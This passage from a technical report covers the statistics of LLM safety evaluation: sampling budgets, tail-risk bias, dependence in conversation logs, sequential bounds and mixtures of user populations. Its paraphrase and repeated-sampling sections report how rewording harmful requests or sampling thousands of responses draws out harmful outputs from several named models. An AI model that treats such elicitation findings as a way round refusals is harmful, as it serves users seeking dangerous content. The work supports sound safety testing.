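Repeated sampling reduces only the second term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Two responses per question reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

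The best split of a budget depends on what a new prompt costs. If obtaining a prompt costs c and each response costs 1, n prompts cost n(c + k) in total. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest at

k = √(cW/B)

When prompts are free, taking one response to each of as many prompts as possible gives the lowest variance. Suppose, however, that an expert has to write each prompt, at 100 times the cost of a response, and that ρ = 0.1, so W/B = 9. The best number of responses per prompt, k, is 30, and the variance is about a sixth of what it would be with one response per prompt on the same budget. If the prompts were free, taking 30 responses per prompt instead of one would nearly quadruple the variance. The same calculation works for the quantile if B and W are computed from the indicators of exceeding q.

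Miller warns against pooling all responses and calculating one standard error as though they were independent. With 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, a harm rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the pooled standard error is 0.10 percentage points, while the correct one is 0.33. The remedy is to average the responses to each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

Repeated responses to a single prompt may not be fully independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled safety prompts repeatedly at several temperatures, which control how random the answers are, and treated each response as an independent trial. Broadwater notes that a deployed service may correlate responses, for instance through shared state or rate limits, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

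### Prompts that rarely fail

Repeated sampling is an inefficient way to estimate an average when new prompts are easy to obtain, but it is the only direct way to learn how failures are distributed across prompts. Angell and colleagues tested five models, comparing the single most likely answer to each harmful request with 10,000 randomly sampled answers, as described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
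|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns also use different sampling settings, so the increase is not due to repetition alone. But Angell and colleagues found that the share of requests with a harmful response rose steadily as they drew more random responses. The ranking of the models can also change with the number of responses. The 8B Llama model failed on fewer requests than Qwen at small numbers of responses, but on more after 1,000.

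The right-hand column shows the share of requests that produce at least one harmful response in k attempts, which is different from the harm rate. If a request has elicitation probability π, at least one of k responses is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − π)^k. At k = 10,000, a request with π = 0.01% has a 63% chance of being counted in that column, about the same chance that a much more dangerous request would have after a few responses. If π is above 0 for every request, the share of failing requests approaches 100% as k grows, even for a model with a tiny harm rate.

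This measure also magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, then 63% of requests with 10,000 harmless responses each would get at least one false flag. For Olmo, 82% of requests produced no flag, so if the judge's false-positive rate was the same for every request, it cannot have been much above 2 in 100,000 for that model's responses. The rate may differ for models that word their refusals differently.

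Rates per prompt and rates per response are easy to confuse, as a test of Anthropic's model Claude 2 shows. According to Kaur, the model card reports that 4 of 328 held-out harmful prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

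If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response lies between 0.24% and 1.22%. The lower figure, 4 out of 1,640, assumes one harmful response per flagged prompt, but the card reports that for one of the four prompts, the problem appeared in about half of the sampled responses. The rate per prompt depends on how many responses are sampled for each prompt. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 10% is flagged 41% of the time with five responses, but 10% of the time with one.

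Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one binary harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents gave the correlation within families or prompts that a reader needs to interpret such a rate.

### The tail of the elicitation probabilities

A tester may want to know how dangerous the worst 1% of prompts are, as measured by the quantile or ES of the prompts' elicitation probabilities. But the tester sees only the share of harmful responses among k samples for each prompt, so some prompts rank among the worst by chance.

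In the extreme case, every prompt has an elicitation probability of exactly 1%. The true 1% quantile is then also 1%. Even with an unlimited number of prompts, the plug-in quantile of the observed shares is much higher unless k is large:

| Responses per prompt | Quantile of the observed shares |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.24% |

This is a problem of nested simulation, in which each observation in an outer sample is itself an average over an inner sample. Banks face it when they simulate many future market scenarios and, within each one, estimate the value of their portfolio by further simulation. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, derived the resulting bias. In terms of prompts, let f(u) be the density of the true values at u and σ²(u) the variance of a single response around a true value of u. With g(u) =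 ½ f(u)σ²(u), the leading terms are

bias of the share above u ≈ −g′(u)/k

bias of the quantile ≈ −g′(q)/(k f(q))

bias of ES ≈ g(q)/(αk)

The 2008 paper prints the last formula without α, but its derivation gives the version above. Noise lifts some prompts over the threshold and drops others below it. In a tail, there are usually more prompts just below the threshold than just above it, so more move up than down. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) points out that the direction of the quantile's bias still depends on the details of the distribution. The leading term of the ES bias is never negative. Collecting more prompts does not reduce this bias, which is opposite in direction to the downward bias that the plug-in ES has when each score is exact.

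The formulas assume smooth distributions whose true spread is large compared with the noise. That assumption fails in the table above, where all the spread is noise and the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. It also fails when k is so small that the observed shares take only a few values.

When the formulas do apply, the tester has to balance two errors. More prompts reduce the variance, and more responses per prompt reduce the bias. With a total of C responses, n = C/k prompts and a bias of θ/k, the mean squared error for the share above u is about

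α(1 − α)k/C + θ²/k²

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k = (2θ²C / (α(1 − α)))^(1/3). The best number of responses per prompt grows in proportion to C^(1/3), and the number of prompts in proportion to C^(2/3). The typical error falls in proportion to C^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many responses, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

In Gordy and Juneja's main example, with normally distributed losses and α = 1%, the best use of 1,024 inner samples is to draw about 6 for each of 170 scenarios. With 64 times the budget, the best number per scenario only quadruples. Such small inner samples suffice because one inner sample is about as variable as the true losses are across scenarios. But for a rare harm, where a prompt's elicitation probability might be 0.1%, a single response has a standard deviation of about 3%, more than 30 times the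 probability. Six responses would almost never distinguish this prompt from one that never fails.

Gordy and Juneja offer two ways to save samples. The first, the jackknife, splits each set of inner samples into parts, recalculates the estimate without each part in turn and uses the differences to cancel the leading term of the bias. With 32 inner samples and a true tail probability of 1%, the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.09 percentage points on average. Splitting the inner samples into two halves reduced this bias to −0.003 points but raised the standard deviation by 23%. Splitting them into 32 parts barely reduced the bias further and raised the standard deviation to almost six times that of the uncorrected estimate.

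The second is to stop early in scenarios clearly far from the threshold. For example, a tester who wants the share of prompts with elicitation probabilities above 10% can stop after 50 harmless responses to a prompt, because a prompt above that threshold has at most a 0.5% chance of producing 50 in a row. *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation* (Broadie, Du and Moallemi, 2011) also chooses the number of inner samples sequentially instead of fixing it in advance.

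### Paraphrases

Even an accurate elicitation probability applies only to one wording. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. They then estimated the elicitation probability of every version by importance sampling, which needs fewer responses than direct sampling. The estimates for different versions of the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimated probability was about one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and 19% for a paraphrase asking how such beliefs "can be most potently spread".

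This comparison uses the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, and the largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high for the same reason as in nested simulation. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled 100 responses directly for the original and the worst paraphrase of 100 requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful response was higher for the worst paraphrases than for the originals, rising from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Noisy estimates therefore don't explain the whole effect, but some of it may come from changes in meaning. In one original request, the user wants to "trick" a shop into a refund, while the paraphrase leaves out the trick and asks for help to proceed legally.

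If wording matters this much, a new paraphrase is more informative than another response to the same wording, although less so than a new topic. With n topics, r wordings of each and k responses to each wording, the variance of the average score is

T/n + V/(nr) + R/(nrk)

where T is the variance between topics, V the variance between wordings of a topic and R the variance between responses to one wording. Suppose these make up 5%, 25% and 70% of the total variance, and a tester has 400 topics and 10,000 responses. With 25 wordings per topic and one response to each, the design effect is 2.2. With one wording per topic and 25 responses to it, the design effect is 8.2.

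## Which guarantees survive when the samples form a dependent sequence?

A tester can correct for correlation within prompt families because their boundaries are known, but many records of a model's behaviour have no such boundaries. In a long conversation, the model generates each reply from the whole exchange so far, and one harmful answer can make the next more likely. An agent that corrupts a file early in a run has to work with that file later. In a deployed service's traffic log, a user who finds a working jailbreak may send it again. In such records, earlier observations influence later ones, and the error of an estimate depends on how quickly that influence fades.

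### Mixing

Suppose that whether a response in a log exceeds the quantile q depends only on whether the previous response did. The probability is 0.5% after a response below q and 50.5% after a response above it. This is a two-state Markov chain, and in the long run 1% of its responses exceed q. The correlation between the exceedance indicators of two responses k apart is λ^k, where λ = 0.505 − 0.005 = 0.5.

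Mixing coefficients measure this kind of fading for sequences in general. Let A be any event that the sequence up to some time determines, and B any event that the sequence from k steps later onwards determines. The α-mixing coefficient is

α(k) = largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)|

A sequence is α-mixing if the coefficient α(k), which is unrelated to the tail fraction α, falls to 0 as k grows. In the chain, α(k) = 0.0099 · 0.5^k, which is about 0.00001 at a distance of ten responses.

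The β-mixing coefficient β(k) is the largest difference between an event's probability under the joint distribution of past and future and its probability if the two were independent. It is always at least 2α(k), as *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) notes, so every β-mixing sequence is also α-mixing. In the chain, β(k) equals 2α(k). According to Lovas and Tukora (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, α-mixing is the weakest of the classical mixing conditions, so theorems that assume only α-mixing cover the most cases. Mixing is geometric if the coefficient falls at least as fast as Cρ^k for some ρ below 1, as it does in the chain.

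### The long-run variance

The number of scores above q again determines the error of the sample quantile, but its variance now also includes the covariances between responses at every distance. Let γₖ be the covariance between the exceedance indicators of two responses k apart. For large N,

variance of the quantile estimate ≈ [α(1 − α) + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)] / (N f(q)²)

The expression in square brackets is the long-run variance, which replaces α(1 − α). The formula for ES changes in the same way:

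variance of the ES estimate ≈ [Var((X − q)⁺) + 2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)] / (α² N)

where cₖ is the covariance between two excesses k responses apart.

In the chain, γₖ = α(1 − α)λ^k, so dependence multiplies the variance of the quantile estimate by 1 + 2(λ + λ² + …) = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.5 this factor is 3. The factor for ES also depends on the sizes of the scores. If each exceedance has a fresh, independent size, the factor is about 2. If the model keeps repeating one response, so that all scores in a run are equal, it is 3. For 10,000 exponential scores and α = 1%, the standard errors are:

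| λ | Chance that an exceedance follows another | Variance factor, quantile | Quantile | ES, independent sizes | ES, equal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 0.0995 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Both estimates still converge at the rate 1/√N. *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series* (Fan, Glynn and Pelger, 2018) proves the central limit theorems behind these formulas for stationary sequences, whose joint distribution does not change over time. The quantile theorem requires a positive, continuous density at q, joint densities for pairs of scores, and an α(k) that falls faster than 1/k. For ES, the required speed depends on the tail. If the scores have a finite moment of order 2 + δ, α(k) must fall faster than k^(−(2 + δ)/δ). That rate is k^(−2) with finite fourth moments, but k^(−11)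 for a Pareto tail with a = 2.2. Geometric mixing is fast enough in either case.

Earlier theorems, including those in Chen's *Nonparametric Estimation of Expected Shortfall* (2008), required exponentially fast mixing. Chen found that smoothing the data first did not estimate expected shortfall more accurately than taking the plain average of the losses beyond the sample quantile.

Testers can also create dependence themselves. Suppose a judge scores every window of ten consecutive turns in an agent run, so that neighbouring windows share nine turns. If a window's score is the sum of ten independent turn scores, the overlap multiplies the variance of the average by 10, so averaging 10,000 windows is about as precise as averaging 1,000 independent ones. Banks do something similar when they estimate ES from overlapping multi-day returns. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under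 overlapping scenarios* (2026) compares six ES estimators on 12 risk factors and 99 equity portfolios, using one year of data and a tail fraction of 2.5%. With overlapping returns, the tail level that the estimated capital actually covered roughly doubled in the median for every estimator, so the capital protected against less extreme losses than intended.

The long-run variance is hard to estimate because it includes covariances at every distance. The usual methods require the tester to choose a smoothing bandwidth or a block length, and Fan and colleagues warn that this choice strongly affects the intervals. One alternative they use is sectioning, in which the tester cuts the log into, say, ten consecutive sections of 1,000 responses, computes ES in each, and treats the ten results as nearly independent. The 95% interval is their average plus or minus 2.26 times their standard deviation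 divided by √10. At α = 1%, however, each section contains only about ten tail observations. For exponential scores, the plug-in ES is then biased downward by about 0.05, and averaging the sections does not remove this bias.

### Clusters of extreme scores

The extremal index θ describes how strongly the most extreme scores cluster. It lies between 0 and 1, and 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster when the threshold is very high. A sequence of N responses then stays below a high threshold about as often as θN independent responses would:

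P(no exceedance) ≈ (1 − p)^(θN)

where p is the probability that a single response exceeds the threshold.

The extremal index θ matters most for a test that finds no harm. If harmful responses follow a two-state chain with λ = 0.5, they come in runs of two on average and θ is 0.5. After 10,000 clean responses, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is then 3/(θN), or 6 per 10,000, compared with 3 per 10,000 for independent responses. With λ = 0.9, the bound is 30 per 10,000. Dividing N by the variance factor (3 for λ = 0.5 and 19 for λ = 0.9) would give bounds of 9 and 57 per 10,000, which are too pessimistic. But a clean log contains no harmful responses from which to estimate θ, so the tester has to get its value from another source.

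Clustering at one threshold may not continue at higher ones. Suppose again that λ = 0.5 and the scores are exponential. If the scores within a run are equal, θ is 0.5 at every high threshold. If they are independent, a response above 10 is followed by another above 10 only about 0.2% of the time, and θ approaches 1 as the threshold rises. The variance factor for the 1% quantile is 3 in both cases.

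Limit theorems for the far tail usually restrict how much extremes can cluster. In *Conditional Extreme Value Estimation for Dependent Time Series*, Bladt, Glargaard and Henningsen (2025) require that, after one extreme score, the expected number of further extremes beyond a given distance in the same block goes to zero as that distance grows.

### Blocking

Most finite-sample bounds for dependent data reduce the problem to independent data by cutting the sequence into blocks. With β-mixing, the argument has four steps:

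1. Cut the N responses into consecutive blocks of m responses.
2. Keep every second block, so that a gap of m responses separates any two blocks.
3. Construct independent copies of these blocks with the same distributions. A coupling theorem guarantees that this is possible in such a way that each copy differs from its original with probability at most β(m).
4. Apply a bound for independent data to the copies, and add the probability that any copy differs from its original. This remainder is at most the number of blocks times β(m).

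For the chain with λ = 0.9, β(m) is 0.0198 · 0.9^m. With 10,000 responses and m = 100, the tester keeps 50 blocks and the remainder is 50 × β(100), or about 0.00003. With m = 10, the tester keeps 500 blocks, but the remainder exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative. Longer blocks reduce the remainder but leave fewer independent pieces.

Bladt and colleagues use gaps that are short compared with the blocks but long enough for the remainder to vanish. In the example, blocks of 900 responses with gaps of 100 would discard a tenth of the data. Dedecker and Merlevède (2023), in *Almost sure invariance principle for the Kantorovich distance*, discard no data in their proof. They handle the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately and add the two errors.

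### Error bounds under mixing

Bartl and Eckstein extend their block estimator for ES to stationary, geometrically β-mixing scores by using only every second block. They assume that the tail fraction α is at least 1% and ρ is below 0.99. The probability that the error exceeds εσ + cLε² is then at most 2·exp(−c′Nε²), as in the independent case except for the constants c and c′. Here σ comes from the long-run variance, and L again bounds the slope of the quantile function.

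Their theorem also requires N to be at most a constant times ε⁻⁴. (The printed theorem reverses this inequality, but the discussion and proof use the upper limit.) The restriction arises because the block length depends on ε, so increasing N with ε fixed adds blocks without lengthening them, and the remainder eventually becomes too large. At the largest permitted N, the exponent Nε² is proportional to √N, so the theorem never guarantees a failure probability smaller than about e^(−c√N).

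Mulumudi and colleagues bound the error of the plug-in ES, even for scores with infinite variance. They assume β-mixing at a rate of at least e^(−ck^γ) for some γ > 0 and a finite moment of order 1 + η, with η at most 1. The error bound then falls like

(ln N / N)^(η/(1 + η))

apart from another logarithmic factor, which they need because their bound covers a whole class of models at once. N/ln N thus takes the place of N. For 10,000 responses it is about 1,090. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ − N^(−O(1)). The tester can choose δ, but the last term is a remainder that falls only like a power of N.

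Mulumudi and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same N/ln N and conclude that the loss is unavoidable. This is consistent with the central limit theorem, in which dependence increases the error by only a constant factor, because the theorem concerns one fixed process while the lower bound allows the worst process for each N. Under geometric mixing, an event of probability p can come in runs of length proportional to ln(1/p), so the rarest events can cluster the most.

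Lovas and Tukora require only α-mixing. To estimate the quantile, they calculate the share of scores at or below t in every block, take the median of these shares for each t, and read the quantile off the resulting curve. This requires no moments at all. For ES, they replace the average of (X − c)⁺ in the minimum formula with the median of its block averages, which requires only a finite mean. For a fixed tolerance and sufficiently long blocks, the probability of a larger error falls as follows:

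| Mixing | Probability of a larger error |
|---|---|
| α(k) falls like k^(−r), with r > 1 | N^(−r) · (ln N)^r |
| α(k) falls geometrically | κ^√N, for some κ < 1 |

The √N comes from balancing two terms. Suppose there are K blocks of length m, and the proof treats blocks as nearly independent only if they are at least g blocks apart. The main term then falls exponentially in K/g, and the remainder falls exponentially in gm. The two exponents are equal when g = √(K/m), which makes both √(Km) = √N. A tester therefore needs four times as many responses to double the exponent, instead of twice as many.

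These bounds also hold if an adversary corrupts a limited number of blocks after seeing the whole sample. Lovas and Tukora say that their accuracy rates are not optimal, and the constants are large. Suppose a tester estimates the 1% quantile, the score that 1% of responses exceed, and wants at most a 5% chance that more than 2% or fewer than 0.5% of responses exceed the estimate. For independent scores, the relative-entropy bound requires about 1,600 responses. Lovas and Tukora's main bound requires more than 360,000 even when the scores are independent, and a simpler version based on Chebyshev's inequality requires about 107,000.

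Knowing the model of the dependence gives much better bounds than knowing only that the sequence is mixing. In the large-deviation bound for independent scores, each response contributes a factor of 1 − s + s·e^(−θ), where θ is the bound's free parameter, not the extremal index. For a two-state chain, this factor is replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix with its exceedance column multiplied by e^(−θ). If 2% of responses exceed the reported 1% quantile and λ = 0.5, the rate is 0.00114, compared with 0.00312 for independent scores. The probability still falls exponentially in N, not in √N. At N = 10,000 the bound is about one in 100,000, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ under independence.

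With λ = 0.5, 10,000 dependent responses are therefore equivalent to 3,333 independent ones for the standard error of the quantile, about 3,700 for this large error, and 5,000 for a clean test. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* also distinguishes several effective sample sizes, one of which depends on the size of the error.

### A cause shared by the whole test

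All of these results require the dependence between responses to fade as they get further apart in the sequence. A cause that affects every response in the test violates this requirement. Suppose a company deploys a model with many system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. The harm rate is 0.05% with half of them and 0.15% with the other half, so the overall rate is 0.1%. A tester picks one system prompt at random and uses it throughout. As the tester collects more responses, the estimate converges to either 0.05% or 0.15%, not to the overall rate.

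Here α(k) does not fall as k grows. The kind of system prompt in use can be identified from a long enough record, whether past or future. Each record indicates the riskier kind with probability 1/2. Since these two events occur together, their joint probability is also 1/2. This gives α(k) = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 at every distance, which is the largest value the coefficient can take.

The correlation between any two responses is only about 0.00025, but with 10,000 responses it multiplies the variance by 3.5 and raises the standard error from 0.032 to 0.059 percentage points. With a million responses, it multiplies the variance by 251. The standard error is then 0.050 points, compared with 0.003 if the responses were independent, and more responses would not reduce it further. The tester won't notice the extra error in the data, because a test with one system prompt shows no variation between system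 prompts.

As with prompt families, the way to reduce this error is to test more system prompts rather than collect more responses to each. With 20 randomly drawn system prompts and 500 responses to each, the standard error is about 0.034 points, almost as low as with independent responses. The same applies to model versions, judges and sampling settings. If the company deploys exactly the system prompt and model version that the tester used, there is no such error, but the result applies only to that combination.

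### Tests that adapt or stop early

Testers often decide what to do next based on earlier results. A red-teamer rewrites a prompt after a refusal, or a company stops a test as soon as the result looks clear. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this. Suppose a tester plans to collect 2,995 responses, which would rule out a harm rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence if none were harmful. The tester finds one harmful response and extends the test to 4,740 responses, the size planned for tests that allow one. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the model passes 7.6% of tests run this way instead of 5%.

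A martingale argument gives a bound that remains valid under both adaptation and early stopping. Let pₜ be the probability that response t is harmful, given everything that happened before it. Let S be the sum of these probabilities so far, k the number of harmful responses so far, and

M = 2^(−k) · e^(S/2)

M starts at 1. Each new response multiplies it by e^(pₜ/2), and a harmful one also halves it. The expected factor is e^(pₜ/2) · (1 − pₜ/2), which is at most 1, so M is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

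By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has at most a 1/20 probability of ever reaching 20. Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, builds sequential tests on the same inequality. Here the inequality implies that S stays below 2(ln 20 + k ln 2) ≈ 6.0 + 1.39k throughout the test with probability at least 95%. Dividing this bound by the number of responses gives an upper bound on the average pₜ. After 10,000 responses, the upper bounds, in harms per 10,000, are as follows:

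| Harms observed | Test size fixed in advance, independent responses | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 12.9 |

A tester who decides in advance to give up at the first harmful response can use e^S instead, setting the process to 0 when harm occurs. If no harm occurs, the bound is ln 20, or 3.0, so the rule of three still holds without loss under adaptation and early stopping.

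With dependent samples, the bound applies to the prompts the tester sent, given the results up to that point, rather than to the deployment population. If an adaptive attacker's prompts are at least as likely to cause harm as ordinary ones, the bound also covers ordinary use. In the two-state chain with λ = 0.5, the probability of harm after a harmless response is half the long-run harm rate. A record with no harmful responses that bounds this probability at 3 per 10,000 therefore bounds the long-run harm rate at 6 per 10,000, the same bound the extremal index gave.

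For graded scores, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. For the mean of i.i.d. scores after t observations, the interval at confidence 1 − δ is

average ± s · √( 2(tw² + 1)/(t²w²) · ln(√(tw² + 1)/δ) )

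where s is the sample standard deviation and w is a constant that the tester sets in advance. The guarantee is approximate and requires slightly more than a finite variance. If the tester chooses w to make the 95% interval as narrow as possible at t = 10,000, the margin there is about 3.03 standard errors instead of 1.96. In one simulated experiment, Waudby-Smith and colleagues monitored ordinary 90% intervals from the 30th to the 10,000th observation. The probability that at least one interval had missed the true value rose quickly above 10%, while for the confidence sequence it never did.

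This method can also bound ES from above. For any threshold c, the mean of c + (X − c)⁺/α is at least ES, so an upper confidence sequence for that mean also holds for ES, provided the tester fixes c before the test. With exponential scores, α = 1% and c at the true quantile, the margin after 10,000 independent responses is about 0.43, compared with 0.28 for a fixed sample size.

The formula assumes i.i.d. scores. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also derive a version for means that change over time and depend on the past. It tracks the running average of the conditional means, much as S does for harm rates. Lindon treats data that arrive in independent clusters, such as the sessions of one user. If each conversation is a cluster, its turns can depend on each other in any way, as long as the tester updates the result only after complete conversations.

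Dedecker and Merlevède proved that, with probability 1, the error of the plug-in ES under α-mixing eventually stays below a constant times √(ln ln N / N)/α. Continuous monitoring therefore widens the error bound very little in the long run. But the theorem doesn't give the sample size beyond which the bound holds, so a tester cannot derive a stopping rule from it.

### How far data can confirm mixing

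A tester cannot prove from a finite log that a sequence is mixing, because a cause that stayed constant during the test would not show up in the log. Lovas and Tukora write that the mixing coefficients of an observed process are rarely known and are difficult to estimate from a single sequence. They say that in practice researchers rely on decay rates already proved for specific models, such as certain Markov chains and models of financial volatility. To use those rates, a tester would have to argue that a conversation or an agent run behaves like one of these models.

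Strong dependence over short distances is easy to see by counting how often one response above q immediately follows another. Among 10,000 independent responses, about 100 exceed q, and about one of those is immediately followed by another. In the chain with λ = 0.5, about 50 of the 100 are immediately followed by another.

Slow changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the share of responses above q alternates between 0.5% and 1.5%, switching with probability 1 in 2,000 after each response. Among 10,000 responses, about 100 would exceed q. At any given short distance, about 1.25 of those would be followed by another exceedance, compared with 1 under independence, and no tester could detect that difference. But the small covariances at many distances add up, making the variance of the count about 5.5 times as large. Comparing long sections of the log is therefore more informative than checking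 correlations at single distances.

Mixing theorems usually also assume that the distribution stays the same, which an update to the model or its safeguards can violate. Fan and colleagues developed a test for changes in ES over time and applied it to returns on US shares and Treasury bonds. The test compares estimates from different parts of the sequence and divides the difference by a quantity that cancels the unknown long-run variance, so the tester doesn't have to choose a bandwidth or know the number of changes in advance. Fan and colleagues recommend running such a test before estimating ES from the whole sequence.

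## What do mixtures of user populations do to the tail and to its estimate?

Even when a model and its safeguards stay the same, different groups of users produce harm scores with different distributions, and all scores together form a mixture. If group j accounts for a share wⱼ of responses, and Pⱼ(X > t) is the probability that one of its scores exceeds t, then

P(X > t) = w₁·P₁(X > t) + w₂·P₂(X > t) + …

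The weights are shares of responses, not of users. A group that makes up 1% of users but sends ten times as many prompts per person as the rest has a weight of about 9%.

### The quantile of a mixture

A mixture's quantile lies between the lowest and the highest of its groups' quantiles, as Bignozzi, Macci and Petrella (2017) note in *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models*. If a score is below every group's quantile, more than a share α of each group's responses exceeds it, so more than a share α of the mixture does too. At most a share α of each group's responses exceeds the highest group quantile, so the same is true of the mixture.

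It is usually not the weighted average of the group quantiles. Suppose 90% of responses go to ordinary users, whose scores are exponential with mean 1, and 10% go to attackers, whose scores are exponential with mean 2. At α = 1%, the two quantiles are 4.61 and 9.21, and their weighted average is 5.07. But 1.36% of all responses exceed 5.07. The true quantile solves

0.9·e^(−q) + 0.1·e^(−q/2) = 0.01

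which gives q = 5.51. Only 0.4% of ordinary users' responses exceed this score, compared with 6.4% of attackers' responses, so attackers produce 64% of the worst hundredth with a tenth of the traffic.

The quantile can also be lower than the weighted average. If 0.5% of responses come from a group that always scores 100 and the rest score 0, the 1% quantile of the mixture is 0, while the weighted average is 0.5.

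### The ES of a mixture

For ES, the weighted average is a lower bound, and the minimum formula gives a short proof. For any fixed c, the expression inside the minimum is an average over responses, so it splits into the groups' averages:

c + E[(X − c)⁺]/α = Σ wⱼ · { c + Eⱼ[(X − c)⁺]/α } ≥ Σ wⱼ · ESⱼ

The inequality holds because ESⱼ is the smallest value the expression in braces can take. It holds for every c, including the one that minimizes the left side and makes it equal to the ES of the mixture. The two sides are equal if one c minimizes every group's expression, that is, if the groups share a quantile. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, gives a longer proof without the minimum formula and credits the shorter approach to Pertaia and Uryasev (2019), who published it in *Fitting heavy-tailed mixture models with CVaR constraints*.

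Tselishchev's proof also shows how the ES of a mixture depends on the ES of each group. The worst fraction α of the mixture's responses consists of the worst fraction αⱼ of each group's responses. The mixture's ES is the average of the groups' ES values at tail fractions αⱼ, weighted in proportion to wⱼαⱼ. In the example, ordinary users supply 36% of the tail with an average score of 6.51, and attackers supply 64% with an average of 7.51, so the mixture's ES is 7.15. The average of the groups' own 1% ES values, 5.61 and 11.21, weighted by wⱼ, is only 6.17.

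The ES of a mixture can even exceed the ES of every group in it. Suppose group A scores 10 with probability 5% and otherwise 0, while group B always scores 5. At α = 10%, both have an ES of 5. In an equal mixture, 2.5% of responses score 10 and 50% score 5, so the worst 10% consists of 2.5% with a score of 10 and 7.5% with a score of 5:

ES = (0.025 × 10 + 0.075 × 5) / 0.1 = 6.25

When group A is tested alone, half of its worst 10% of responses are zeros. In the mixture, responses from group B replace those zeros. A tester who checks each group against a limit of 5 would pass both, even though the deployed system exceeds the limit.

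The excess is bounded if scores are never negative. Suppose every group's ES is at most R, and set c = R in the minimum formula. At most a share α of each group's scores is above R, so these scores add at most R to the expression. The mixture's ES is therefore at most 2R, for any number of groups and any weights.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the ES of a sum never exceeds the sum of the ES values. A sum adds several scores for the same response, so one category's low score can offset another's high score, whereas each response in a mixture comes from only one group. Tselishchev combines the two inequalities to show that averaging several scores is never riskier than drawing one of them at random with the same weights.

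### Why the heaviest tail wins

A group with a heavy tail eventually dominates the mixture's tail, however small its weight. Suppose 99.9% of responses have exponential scores with mean 1, and the other 0.1% have Pareto scores with a = 2. The two groups contribute 0.999·e^(−t) and 0.001/t² to the probability of exceeding t. An exponential falls faster than any power, so the Pareto term is larger once t exceeds about 11.9. If the Pareto group had a smaller weight, its term would still become the larger one, but at a higher score.

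| α | Quantile without the Pareto group | Quantile of the mixture | Share of the tail from the Pareto group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 9.33 | 11% |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 31.6 | almost 100% |

At α = 1%, the Pareto group raises the true ES only slightly, from 5.61 to 5.63. But it makes the variance of the scores infinite, so the central limit theorem for ES no longer applies.

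A test may contain no sign of this. Among 10,000 random responses, about ten come from the Pareto group, and the largest of these is typically around 4, while the largest score from the other group is nearly 10. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (Panov and Morozova, 2021) shows that when the heavy-tailed group's weight shrinks as the sample grows, and the expected number of draws from that group stays bounded, the sample maximum behaves in the limit as though the group did not exist. For an exponential majority and a Pareto minority, the number of minority draws has to outgrow (ln N)^a before they determine the maximum. With N = 10,000 and a = 2, (ln N)^a is about 85, well above the ten or so minority draws in this test.

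### Groups that the test misses

A test may include no one from a small group. If one user in 1,000 belongs to the group, a test that takes one response from each of 1,000 random users has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including no members. Taking ten responses from each of 100 random users instead raises that chance to 90%. If there are 50 separate groups of this size, a test of 1,000 random users misses about 18 of the groups on average.

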